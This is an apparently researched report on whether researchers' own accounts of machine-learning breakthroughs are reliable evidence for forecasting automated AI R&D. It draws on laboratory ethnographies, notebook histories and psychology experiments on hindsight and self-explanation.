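# How far researchers' accounts of machine-learning breakthroughs can be trusted as forecasting evidence

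## The question and the kinds of account

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn to do things from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its products, such as chatbots and image recognisers, have improved very quickly since about 2012, and anyone who wants to forecast what comes next needs some view of why. Forecasters usually look to what the researchers themselves have said in papers announcing methods, memoirs, podcast interviews and survey replies. In this report, *account* means any statement by researchers of how an advance came about.

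Researchers' accounts of breakthroughs have become evidence in a high-stakes dispute over how much faster AI will improve once AI systems do most of the research and development (R&D). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that develop AI. How much faster AI improves will depend heavily on what drove progress when people did the research. If progress came mostly from running many experiments and keeping what worked, then AI that runs experiments well could drive it more or less by itself. If it came from a few rare ideas, automating the routine work would help less, because routine work wasn't the bottleneck. And if it came mostly from growing computing power, neither people nor AI systems will make much progress without more chips.

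All three positions have defenders. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects experiments to drive progress. He argues that mathematicians want understanding, so a machine that grinds through conjectures gives them only part of what they want. AI companies want a recipe that trains a better model and care little whether anyone can explain it, so grinding is more useful to them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise holds that most progress is incremental. On the other side, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent AI models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and that the models had never seen. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, and their best effort reached 15% of the human technique's gain. The test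 covered only one technique, but a large budget for experiments was not enough to match it.

The sharpest disagreement about chips is in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation Patel (2026) hosted. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10 to 20% chance that within three years better AI will enormously speed up AI research with a fixed amount of computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance above 50%.

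*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where participants with strong views fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress and the other an early plateau. The camps held different assumptions about how AI research works, and each could explain away awkward evidence. For example, one observer might see a bottleneck where another sees a problem that better software will soon remove. New data may therefore not settle the disagreement, but some of the assumptions behind it are claims about the past that can be checked.

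### Some terms

A machine-learning *model* is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. *Training* adjusts those numbers until the function does well on example data. *Compute* is the computing power used for training and experiments, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or hours of chip time. Researchers compare models on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. When a new model beats an old one, researchers typically use an *ablation* to find out which changes were responsible. They retrain the model with one component removed or reverted to its older version, and measure how far performance falls.

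*Algorithmic progress* is improvement that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. It is measured by the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write this gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new one matches its performance with C/f(C), so a gain of 4 means a quarter of the compute. They use a function because the gain may be larger on a large training run than on a small one, in which case the method is *scale-dependent*.

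Over the history of the field nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out the conventional workaround, which is to assume that

capability = quality of algorithms × training compute

and to solve for the middle term. If an index of capability rose eightfold while compute rose fourfold, algorithms must have become twice as good. Economists estimate technical progress in much the same way, as the growth left over once they have counted labour and capital. The trouble with a leftover is that everything unmeasured ends up in it, better data and luckier tuning included. The formula also assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* rejects that assumption.

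Toner and colleagues define AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. They divide it roughly between research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas should get compute, and research engineers, who write the code, keep experiments from crashing and find bugs. *AI R&D automation* means AI systems doing these tasks, anywhere from helping with a script to controlling the whole process.

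### Insight, trial and error, and compute

Progress comes from insight when researchers have a reason to expect a particular change to work before they run the experiment. It comes from trial and error when they try many changes, with only weak expectations about which will work, and keep the ones that do. It comes from compute when the same methods do better because they use more computation.

These are easier to define than to separate. More compute allows more trials, while an idea, even a vague one, affects which trials a team runs and so how many it needs. Sherburn (2026) uses this overlap to measure *research taste*, the skill of choosing problems and experiments that turn out to be worth doing. The benchmark, *TasteVal*, tests only the choice of experiments. A researcher who matches an expert's score with half the experimental compute is said to have twice the expert's taste. Under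 this definition, good judgement and more compute are interchangeable, at least within the range of the test.

In an earlier interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of several of the field's best-known papers, described the years from 2012 to 2020 as a time of trying one thing after another until something interesting happened. He also said that ideas are a bottleneck, and that in the 1990s people had pretty good ideas but computers too small to convince anyone. These statements don't contradict each other, but a forecaster could quote him as evidence that breakthroughs come from trial and error, from insight or from compute.

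### Where the gain came from, and where the discovery came from

Some of the confusion comes from treating two questions as one. The *source of the gain* is what made the new system better than the old one, whether the method, more compute, more data or better tuning. The *source of the discovery* is how people found the improvement, whether through a guiding idea, many trials, luck or borrowing from somebody else. A researcher who is asked why a system worked may well describe how the team found it.

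Consider an invented case. A team spends a year trying to improve one layer of a neural network (a layer is one of the processing stages that the data pass through in turn). Two hundred versions fail. Version 201 works, and the team trains a full model with it. In the meantime new chips have arrived, so the new model gets twice the compute of the old one. The benchmark score goes from 60 to 70 and the paper credits the layer. Some time later another group does the two runs that the team skipped:

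| | Old compute | Twice the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old layer | 60 | 67 |
| New layer | 61 | 70 |

Doubling the compute would have brought seven of the ten points without the new layer. So most of the gain came from compute, and the team found the layer by trial and error. How the team found the layer doesn't determine how much it contributed, or vice versa. If one member had got the idea in an afternoon from an article on human vision, the four scores would be the same. If the team had gone through the same two hundred failures but found a layer that scored 69 on the old compute, the story of the search would be unchanged, but almost all the credit for the gain would go to the layer.

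In the table, the new layer adds one point with the old compute and three points with twice as much, so no single figure describes its contribution. The same is true of real methods. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one item at a time. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient when they set an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient when they set a harder one.

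A forecaster needs both answers. The source of the discovery indicates what kind of work an AI system would have had to do, and two hundred runs of a well-defined experiment suit AI agents. The source of the gain indicates how much that work would have improved the result, which in the invented case is three points, or one point without the new chips. A forecaster who takes "two hundred runs" and "ten points" from the same paper and concludes that automated runs will add points at that rate overestimates the gain by a factor of at least three.

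The distinction also resolves some apparent conflicts between researchers' accounts. One concerns AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 set off the present boom. In *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, the researcher Andrej Karpathy gives most of the credit for it to the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, and to the people who built the tools for collecting and labelling images. He says the network itself would have looked very familiar to a specialist in 1989. Sutskever, who helped to build AlexNet, told Patel that it took two GPUs (the graphics chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning), and concluded that research does not need the largest computers. Only Karpathy's account makes compute sound decisive, but he is explaining where the gain came from, while Sutskever is describing how much compute a team needs to make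 a discovery and prove it. The two accounts are compatible because the GPUs available in 2012 were already the product of decades of other people's engineering.

### Who writes an account, when, and for what

A research paper is written after the results are known, for reviewers and other researchers, and its authors stand to gain publication, citations and perhaps their next job. All of this favours a clean story centred on the new method. There is little incentive to report failed runs, which take up space and earn no credit. But a paper usually describes the method in enough detail for others to try it, so its claims about the source of the gain are easier to challenge than those in a memoir.

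Memoirs are published years after the events, when everyone knows which ideas succeeded. They are written for the general public, by people with a reputation to protect and a book to sell. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* draws on the memoir of Fei-Fei Li, who led the making of ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images. Li recalls that in 2007 a mentor warned her that she had taken the idea "way too far". There is no particular reason to doubt this, but the warning makes a good story only because ImageNet succeeded. Researchers who ignored the same advice and failed usually don't publish memoirs about it, so readers who judge by such stories will overestimate how often bold ideas succeed.

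Interviews can take place at any time after the events, and the interviewer's questions steer them. Patel asked Sutskever for the history because, as he put it, "you were actually there". At the time of the interview, Sutskever headed SSI, a company that had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals. Patel asked how SSI would recognise the next transformer without the compute its rivals have, and Sutskever answered that it had enough. A history in which great ideas needed few chips supports SSI's business plan. That is a reason to check the history, but it may still be true, and the number of GPUs used for AlexNet is easy to check.

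In a survey, the investigators choose the date and the questions, and they pool the answers. Respondents have little to gain, so they have less reason to boast but also less reason to think hard. Survey questions tend to be about research in general, so there is often no particular event to compare an answer with. Some studies of this kind are also very small. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites two earlier interview studies on automated AI research, one with eight researchers and one with five.

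The last kind of account is the running log, such as a lab notebook, a code history, a dated list of experiments, or messages between colleagues. People write these during the work to help themselves and their teammates, for example to find a bug the following week. They don't yet know how the work will turn out, so they can't shape the record to fit the result. However, logs have gaps, and most of the interesting ones are private. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, got unusual access to one leading company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Even for those who saw the redacted material, much of it had several plausible interpretations.

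Every kind of account except the log is a *post-hoc reconstruction*, a story of the work put together after its outcome is known. Reconstruction isn't necessarily dishonest, and sometimes it is the stated purpose. *You Could've Invented Transformers* proposes a tutorial that would derive the transformer, one logical step at a time, from primitive language models. Patel retells a similar argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier, and treats it as a clue to what automated research will achieve. Such an exercise can show that a path to the transformer existed, but not that the inventors took it or that a researcher in 2015 could have told it apart from the paths that led nowhere.

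### Three tests

A reader can check an account against records made at the time, the recollections of independent witnesses, and experiments that test the claimed cause. Few accounts allow all three checks, and the checks do not apply equally to the two sources.

Records are mostly useful for checking accounts of how a discovery was made. If a researcher remembers starting from a principle, but the dated experiments include forty unrelated attempts before anyone mentions that principle, the researcher has misremembered the order. A missing record proves much less, because people do not write down everything they think.

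Witnesses are more useful the more independent they are, but independence is rarer than it looks. Co-authors who have told one another the same story at conferences for ten years are closer to one witness than to several. A witness from a rival laboratory is better, as is a colleague who left before the result became famous. Agreement counts for more when it goes against the witness's own interest, as when an inventor concedes that the idea was already circulating.

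Experiments mostly provide evidence about the gain. Gundlach and colleagues reverted past changes to language models one at a time in a small transformer and found that most had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also found that several changes together saved less than the product of their separate savings, so combining the results of successful ablations can exaggerate the total gain. The transformers in their scaling experiments had at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, and a method whose benefit depends on scale can help little in a small model but work as well as claimed in a large one.

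The source of a discovery is much harder to test by experiment, because the inventors already know the answer and can't repeat the search without it. Owen and Bye came fairly close to such a test by giving the problem to AI models that had not been exposed to the solution. Their result measures how hard the technique was for those models to find, but it is only weak evidence of how the human inventors found it.

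## What observers saw in laboratories and notebooks

Experiments reveal so little about how people make discoveries that the best evidence comes from observers who watched the work, or from notes the researchers wrote at the time. From the 1970s on, sociologists, psychologists and historians collected both, mostly in biology. Studies of AI laboratories came later. The scientists in the early studies worked on hormones, plant proteins and liver tissue, but they wrote papers for journals and competed for credit, as machine-learning researchers do.

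### Medawar's complaint

In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, a 1964 BBC talk, the biologist Peter Medawar answered yes, because a paper misrepresents "the processes of thought" that led to the work. He was not accusing papers of false facts or mistaken interpretations. In a standard biology paper, the results come before the discussion, where the authors pretend to ask themselves for the first time whether the results mean anything. This format implies that scientists collect facts with an open mind and then generalise. Medawar thought this impossible, because scientists begin with an expectation, really a guess, that determines which experiments they do and which observations they treat as relevant. He wanted the discussion moved to the front.

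His complaint depends on a distinction between *discovery*, how somebody arrives at an idea, and *justification*, the grounds for accepting it. According to Lynch and Coulter, in *Discovery and discovering work in the sciences*, mid-twentieth-century philosophers used this distinction to leave discovery to psychology and accident and study the logic of evidence instead. In these terms, claims about what produced a gain belong to justification, while accounts of how a discovery came about are history.

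Medawar's word "fraud" seems wrong, because a paper is supposed to justify a result. Readers want to know whether a drug works, and knowing the order in which the authors had their ideas doesn't help them. Nobody calls a mathematical proof fraudulent because it leaves out the failed attempts. But a forecaster wants to know about the search, and has only a document that the authors wrote for another purpose. Medawar gave no data; he offered his view as a hypothesis and left it to later speakers in the series to supply the facts.

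### Twenty-one months in a hormone laboratory

The French philosopher Bruno Latour went to look for himself. Between October 1975 and August 1977 he observed a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California that isolated and synthesised hormones from the brain. He had an office there and a part-time job as a technician. He could sit in on most discussions and read the laboratory's files, including drafts and letters. Latour and Woolgar (1979), in *Laboratory Life*, used this material to ask how a claim becomes a fact. They sorted scientific statements into five types, according to how much qualification surrounds them. The wording of the examples below is invented, but the claim is one that the laboratory worked on:

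| Type | Character | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conjecture | Perhaps somatostatin also blocks the release of growth hormone. |
| 2 | Claim, with comment on the evidence | There is some evidence that somatostatin blocks it, but the tests are few. |
| 3 | Claim, with its source | One group has reported that somatostatin blocks it. |
| 4 | Plain assertion | Somatostatin blocks the release of growth hormone. |
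| 5 | Taken for granted | We gave the rats somatostatin to keep their growth hormone low. |

A statement moves down the table when other researchers drop the qualifications, and back up when someone restores one. Latour and Woolgar followed one of the laboratory's papers, which concluded that a synthetic hormone worked as well in rats as the natural one. Fifty-three papers cited it between 1974 and 1977. Of these, 31 helped establish the conclusion simply by using it as a fact, four added new data in support of it, and one raised doubts about a measurement.

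The scheme is rougher than the table suggests. Latour and Woolgar concede that a reference can weaken a statement, by reminding readers that somebody had to make the claim, or strengthen it, by showing that it has support. Still, a type 5 statement doesn't mention who found the fact, when or how, which makes the fact easier to use but its history harder to trace.

The book also shows a researcher's account of his own work changing within months. He had been testing peptides (small proteins) on animals without much success. One of them, bombesin, had effects similar to those of another, neurotensin, although their structures were unrelated. He then read another group's paper on how neurotensin affected the temperature of rats in the cold. He had bombesin in the laboratory, so he tried it and found it 100,000 times as active as neurotensin.

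When Latour asked why he had tried it, the researcher said that he had long wanted a good test for effects on the central nervous system, had tried several things, and then this paper came along. Two months later he called it a "logical idea", given how important temperature regulation is for frogs, the animals in which bombesin was first found. In the article he sent to *Science*, the experiment appeared to follow from bombesin's importance for the nervous system, which the experiment itself had shown. The experiment's origin disappeared from the published accounts gradually. According to a footnote in Latour and Woolgar, the first published paper still mentioned the similarity between the peptides, and only the next one started from their role in the nervous system.

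The bombesin researcher gave his experiment a better reason than it had had, which makes research look more guided by ideas than it is. Medawar had nearly the opposite complaint, that papers hide the guess behind an experiment and so understate the role of ideas. Machine-learning papers usually open with the reasoning behind a method, so the bigger worry for them is probably that they exaggerate how much that reasoning guided the work.

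Latour and Woolgar also describe a cell-based laboratory test that worked in some places but not in others. A scientist from a nearby laboratory told Latour that one day the test's inventor got the idea that selenium in the local water might be responsible. They pieced together a longer version from interviews. A graduate student had taken a course on selenium because her university required credits outside her field. Her group regularly held seminars on such outside subjects, and at one of them she mentioned a suggestion that certain cancers were distributed across the United States in the same way as selenium in the water. The inventor was in the audience, and he was trying to explain why his test worked only in some places. He would hardly have had his idea without the student.

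### Observers tell stories too

Latour and Woolgar admit that their version of the selenium story is "as much a constructed tale as the first". The two versions differ on the chemistry. In the short one, the test worked wherever selenium was high, but in the long one, the inventor suspected that high selenium marked the places where it failed. Latour and Woolgar don't resolve the contradiction. Readers should therefore put little weight on the details, all of which come from recollections.

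The bombesin case is much stronger, because Latour was in the laboratory at the time and could compare what the same man said on different occasions. The comparison doesn't depend on the authors' philosophy, which holds that the reality of a scientific object is a consequence of scientists' work rather than its cause. Many scientists would find that view absurd, but they could still accept that the researcher changed his explanation.

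A more serious limit is that this was only one laboratory, and it had volunteered to be observed. A single case can prove that researchers sometimes replace a chance connection with a logical one in their papers, but not how often they do so, which a forecaster would want to know.

### Successive drafts

At about the same time, the sociologist Karin Knorr, later Knorr-Cetina, was observing a research group that worked on plant proteins. Her paper *The Scientist as an Analogical Reasoner* draws on a year of these observations, in 1976 and 1977, to criticise the theory that scientific innovation comes from creative metaphors. Her book *The Manufacture of Knowledge* (1981) compares successive drafts of a paper about recovering protein from potatoes with the laboratory work that the paper described.

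The project began in the laboratory because a technique looked promising and the equipment happened to be available. The first draft of the paper instead introduced the technique as the answer to a practical problem. After colleagues criticized the draft, the authors deleted some statements, softened others and moved material around, which took the published version even further from what had happened in the laboratory.

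*New developments in science studies*, Knorr-Cetina's later review of the first laboratory ethnographies, identifies several concerns that they share. One is that research is opportunistic, meaning that scientists work with whatever the local situation offers. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent witnesses, because the observers also shared a view of science as something that scientists construct, and Knorr-Cetina notes that the results vary with the observers' theoretical outlook. The drafts are better evidence than the general conclusion, since anyone can compare two versions of a paragraph.

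### What biochemists wrote and what they said

If papers tidy up the story, one natural remedy is to ask the scientists in person. Gilbert and Mulkay (1984) began with roughly that plan in *Opening Pandora's Box*. They had heard of a dispute among biochemists who studied how cells make ATP, the molecule that stores and carries energy inside them, and they hoped to find out what was really going on. In 1979 and 1980 they interviewed 34 of these scientists, usually for two and a half to three hours each. According to the book's chapter *A possible history of the field*, these were about half of the British and American researchers who had published more than occasionally on the subject.

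Another chapter, *Contexts of scientific discourse*, compares two papers with interviews of their main authors. One author, given the pseudonym Leman, had written about a new model of how ATP forms. Biochemists had long assumed that a cell uses energy to make ATP. In the new model, the cell uses that energy mainly to release the finished ATP from the enzyme. Leman's paper presented the model as one suggested by recent results from several laboratories, and then proposed a critical test.

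In the interview, Leman told a different story. The head of his laboratory had come running into a seminar, pulled him out and explained the idea in about 30 seconds. Leman thought at once that it must be right, and they sat down to design experiments. The paper cited some of the results of those experiments as having suggested the model. The "several laboratories" seem to have been no more than two, and Leman had worked in one of them. The paper was partly right, because the idea had come to the head of the laboratory while he was looking over old data. But it left out how he got from the old data to the idea, which is what somebody studying discovery most wants to see.

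The other author, whom the book calls Spender, had measured how many protons cross a membrane inside the cell. His paper presented this as a new method that confirmed an accepted number. In the interview he said that many people had doubted the number, and some had doubted that the protons crossed at all. The methods section is supposed to let any competent scientist repeat the work, but he called that impossible because so much depends on skills that the experimenter takes for granted. He said he had used one particular sugar compound because somebody in Japan had used it ten years earlier and he had seen no good reason to change.

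Gilbert and Mulkay conclude that scientists have two vocabularies. In the *empiricist repertoire*, the facts lead to the conclusion and any competent person would have reached it. In the *contingent repertoire*, the outcome depends on hunches, personal skill, friendships and ambition, and might have been different. Scientists use only the first in papers, but in conversation they move between the two, often within a few sentences.

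The interviews are not necessarily more accurate than the papers, because interviews have conventions too. A scientist who talks to an interested listener for three hours may well tell a dramatic story, with the running professor and the flash of insight. Gilbert and Mulkay kept hearing incompatible but convincing versions of the same events, and eventually gave up trying to decide between them. They could write a coherent short history of the field for their readers only by ignoring the conflicts, as *A possible history of the field* admits.

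They may have given up too soon. It is probably impossible to establish whether Leman was as excited as he remembered, but a forecaster can use dated notes and author lists to check whether the experiments came after the idea and how many laboratories were involved. Interviews are most useful when they contain claims that can be checked this way, and a forecaster can ignore much of the rest.

### Who discovered pulsars?

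Before he wrote *Laboratory Life* with Latour, Steve Woolgar studied the discovery of pulsars by interviewing the people involved. Pulsars are dense, spinning stars whose radio signals reach the Earth as regular pulses, and radio astronomers at Cambridge first identified them in 1967. The American Institute of Physics' *Steve Woolgar research materials on pulsars, 1973-1976* contains his interviews with 39 physicists and astronomers, including Jocelyn Bell, the student who first noticed the signal, and Antony Hewish, her supervisor. Woolgar published on their differing accounts in 1976. Latour and Woolgar, summarising a later part of this work, report that the astronomers disagreed even about the published reports by one of the Cambridge investigators. Some thought the reports inconsistent and took this as a sign of deliberate secrecy, while others saw no inconsistency.

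The argument over credit for discovering pulsars went on for decades. In *Analysis of the pulsar discovery*, a letter to a newspaper, Hewish objected to the statement that Bell had done the actual work. He wrote that he had thought of the survey and designed the telescope. By his account, Bell ran the survey and reported an unusual source, and he decided to investigate it more closely. Replying to similar remarks by Hewish, the Cambridge physicist Brian Josephson said the discovery came about chiefly because Bell insisted that the signals might come from space, while Hewish thought they were probably interference.

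These versions agree about most of what happened, including who built the telescope and who noticed the signal. They differ on whose judgement kept the investigation going, which is the part that matters most for research taste. The telescope's paper charts can't settle that, because they recorded only the signals.

Bell, writing under her married name, Bell Burnell, recalls in *Pulsar discovery* that other astronomers told her how they "nearly discovered pulsars". She collected the cases where somebody had actually seen the pulses, the earliest of which dates from 1957. Lynch and Coulter explain why such people rarely appear in histories. Following the sociologist Augustine Brannigan, they treat discovery as a status that a scientific community grants afterwards, and only for a finding it judges to be true and new. An astronomer who saw pulses in 1957 may have done much the same things as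 Bell did ten years later, up to the last step. A forecaster would have to count both to learn how often that kind of work leads to a discovery, but the near misses survive mostly as anecdotes.

The scientific community decided later what the pulsar signals meant and who deserved the credit, but its decision didn't change what was on the charts. Bell Burnell recalls that she found the second pulsar late one evening during routine analysis, and that the group confirmed it with new observations in the early hours of the morning. Dated records can support or refute both claims.

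### Recording the meetings

In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year with four molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He relied less on anyone's memory by recording their weekly meetings, where members present new results and the group argues about them. He described the work in *How Scientists Think* (1997) and several other papers.

More than half of the results the scientists discussed were unexpected. The scientists usually blamed the method first and repeated the experiment or changed the conditions. If the surprise persisted, they looked for a new explanation. They also used analogies constantly, almost always to closely related cases. A biologist puzzled by one gene would compare it with a similar gene, often in another organism. Comparisons from outside biology were very rare and mostly served to explain something to a colleague.

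When Dunbar later asked the researchers how they had reached a conclusion, they generally remembered the conclusion but not the analogies that had helped them reach it. This may explain why memoirs give a different impression. A scientist who works out the structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its tail will remember the dream, but is likely to forget a colleague's remark about a related virus. If Dunbar is right, researchers' recollections exaggerate the role of distant, brilliant comparisons because the ordinary ones are forgettable.

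The numbers warrant caution because the investigators had to judge from conversation whether a result was unexpected, and scientists who have just been surprised may deny it. Dunbar also chose successful laboratories, and a tape of a meeting misses what people thought outside the meeting. These problems have little effect on the finding about memory, which depends only on comparing what people said on tape with what they could recall afterwards.

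### A discovery in the notebooks

Older discoveries were not taped, but notebooks sometimes survive. The historian Frederic L. Holmes used them to reconstruct several investigations almost day by day. In *Hans Krebs: The Formation of a Scientific Life* (1991), he traced the German biochemist's discovery of how the liver makes urea, which mammals excrete to get rid of surplus nitrogen. He worked from Krebs's notebooks, which he had gone through with Krebs himself.

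Krebs began his work on urea in 1931 with a technique more than a theory. He had learned in Otto Warburg's laboratory to keep thin slices of tissue alive and measure their chemistry, and he thought the method might work for urea. With a medical student, Kurt Henseleit, he added one substance after another to slices of liver and measured how much urea they produced. Ammonia raised the output, as they expected, but most of the other substances had little effect.

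After some months they tried ornithine, an amino acid, together with ammonia. Urea output rose sharply, and they had no theory to explain why. They tested related substances, but none had the same effect. They then reduced the amount of ornithine and found that even a little yielded far more urea than its own nitrogen could account for, so the liver had to be reusing the ornithine rather than consuming it as raw material.

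The last step relied on something biochemists had known for nearly thirty years, that a liver enzyme splits another amino acid, arginine, into urea and ornithine. If the liver could also build arginine from ornithine, ammonia and carbon dioxide, the process would form a cycle that released urea and regenerated ornithine at each turn. Krebs and Henseleit published this cycle in 1932.

The notebooks show that the ornithine effect was found months before the cycle, although textbooks present the cycle first and derive the effect from it. The effect was found by trial and error, and then an insight, or several small ones, led to the explanation. Neither step would have got far without Warburg's technique. Whether this discovery came from ideas or from experiments therefore depends on which part of it is meant.

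Notebooks mostly record what people did. A page shows that Henseleit put ornithine into the flask on a certain day, but not why. Holmes had to work out the reasons from inference and from the memory of an old man who had told the story before. The notebooks do establish the order of the experiments and how many of them led nowhere.

Holmes also studied the drafts of Antoine Lavoisier, the eighteenth-century French chemist, and found that Lavoisier developed some of his ideas while writing and rewriting his papers. This is evidence against the idea that papers only cover up the thinking. An argument developed this late can't have guided the experiments, but it may still be part of the discovery, and it may be correct. If researchers added an explanation afterwards, that is a reason to doubt their account of how the work happened, but not yet a reason to doubt the explanation.

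### What accounts leave out

The best-documented loss is the order of events. The bombesin researcher and Leman both published reasons that came after the experiments or ideas those reasons were supposed to have prompted, and an observer saw this happen in the bombesin case. Such changes make the work look more deliberate than it was.

Papers cite other papers, so there is usually a record of ideas borrowed from published work. Seminar remarks, unpublished drafts and colleagues' hunches leave no reference, though such sources were decisive for Leman and apparently for the inventor of the cell test. Histories that researchers write from the published literature will therefore give too much credit to the people named on the papers.

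Researchers' accounts also leave out most failures. This omission matters most to anyone who wants to automate research, because the number of failed attempts determines how much compute and labour a discovery takes. The studies also provide fewer figures on this omission than on any other. Holmes followed the fruitless trials in one investigation, and Dunbar counted surprises, but none of these studies measured how many failed experiments lie behind a typical paper.

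The final result, its supporting measurements, the main materials and the published sources tend to remain. Even the description of the method is incomplete, as Spender said, but other specialists can often work from it.

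## Experiments on hindsight and attempts to retrace innovations

The bombesin researcher gave Latour one reason for his experiment when first asked, and a more logical one two months later. He may have knowingly improved the story, or he may have come to believe the new version. An observer can't easily tell which, because nobody recorded what he was thinking when he did the experiment. Psychologists can avoid this problem by recording people's opinions before anyone knows the outcome, or by setting up the cause of a decision themselves and then asking people to explain the decision.

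### Knowing how it turned out

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the description and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Others did the same after reading an extra sentence saying which outcome had happened. The sentence came in four versions, one for each outcome, so most of these students read a false one.

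Students who had not been told an outcome put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. A false report that the Gurkhas had won raised the average for a Gurkha victory from 21% to 38%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, people who had read that an outcome occurred rated it more likely than those who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The students also disagreed about which facts mattered. On a seven-point scale of relevance, those who believed the British had won gave 5.8 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.1.

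Revising an estimate after the event can be reasonable, since a Gurkha victory would be some evidence that the Gurkhas were stronger than they looked. In a second experiment, Fischhoff therefore told students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, but the shift was still 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed the answers of other students who hadn't heard the outcome, and the shift was 8.7 points. Students could not disregard the outcome, and they expected people who had never heard it to see the same signs.

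A related study comes closer to what happens when somebody writes a memoir. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Up to six months later, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to the rest. Many events they had called nearly impossible did happen, but hardly any of the events they remembered calling nearly impossible had. They therefore remembered being better forecasters than they were. If researchers remember their hunches this way, they will overstate their research taste even when they aren't boasting.

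The size of the effect is uncertain, so ten points is not a standard correction that can be applied to a memoir. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 work and two failures. The successful one, with 890 participants, repeated the second experiment, which is the most relevant here because its participants, like someone writing a memoir, had to think as if they did not know the outcome.

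### Explaining one's own choices

Most accounts of a discovery also say what idea led the team to try the change. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people are often wrong about why they did something, even a few minutes later. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that position had affected their choice when the interviewers suggested it.

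Another of their studies worked like an ablation. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby, and rated its emotional impact. Some read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made almost no difference to the ratings, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their own reactions mostly infer a plausible cause, as an outsider would, rather than remember what went on in their heads. They are right when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. A researcher who explains why a network improved without having run the ablation is in much the same position.

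They also discuss an older experiment that is closer to invention. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When somebody was stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and the person typically thought of the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. One participant, a professor of psychology, reported thinking about swinging across a river and picturing monkeys in trees. Maier gave some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one, and all of them credited the useless hint. His volunteers seem to have forgotten an ordinary hint in the same way that Dunbar's biologists forgot the ordinary analogies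 that had helped them.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They admit that the shoppers who compared stockings may have denied the effect of position to avoid sounding silly, and that their studies don't show that people can never be right about causes. Researchers also remember more about a month spent on one bug than shoppers do about a brief look at stockings. The results are a reason to distrust confident causal explanations in interviews, but they don't show how often scientists' explanations are wrong.

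Sudden ideas also tend to feel true, whether or not they are. Laukkonen and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, showed 300 people factual claims, some of which contained a scrambled word. People rated claims, even false ones, as more likely to be true if they had just solved the anagram in them, especially if the solution came with an "aha". Unscrambling a word is no evidence for the sentence it appears in, so the feeling of insight must have spread from the puzzle to the claim. Solutions that come with an "aha" do tend to be correct, so the feeling has some value as evidence. But an inventor's recollection of knowing at once that an idea was right, such as Leman's, is weak evidence for the idea and even weaker evidence that the idea produced the later success.

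### Credit that adds up to more than 100%

Machine-learning papers usually have several authors, and an interviewer often talks to only one of them. In the classic study of how people divide credit, Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly (1979) asked husbands and wives what share of various household tasks each of them did. According to *Who's Really Doing the Work?* (Schroeder, 2017), each couple's shares added up to 103% on average. The spouses also claimed too much responsibility for starting arguments and making a mess, so vanity can't be the whole explanation, and another part is that people see all of their own work but only some of anyone else's.

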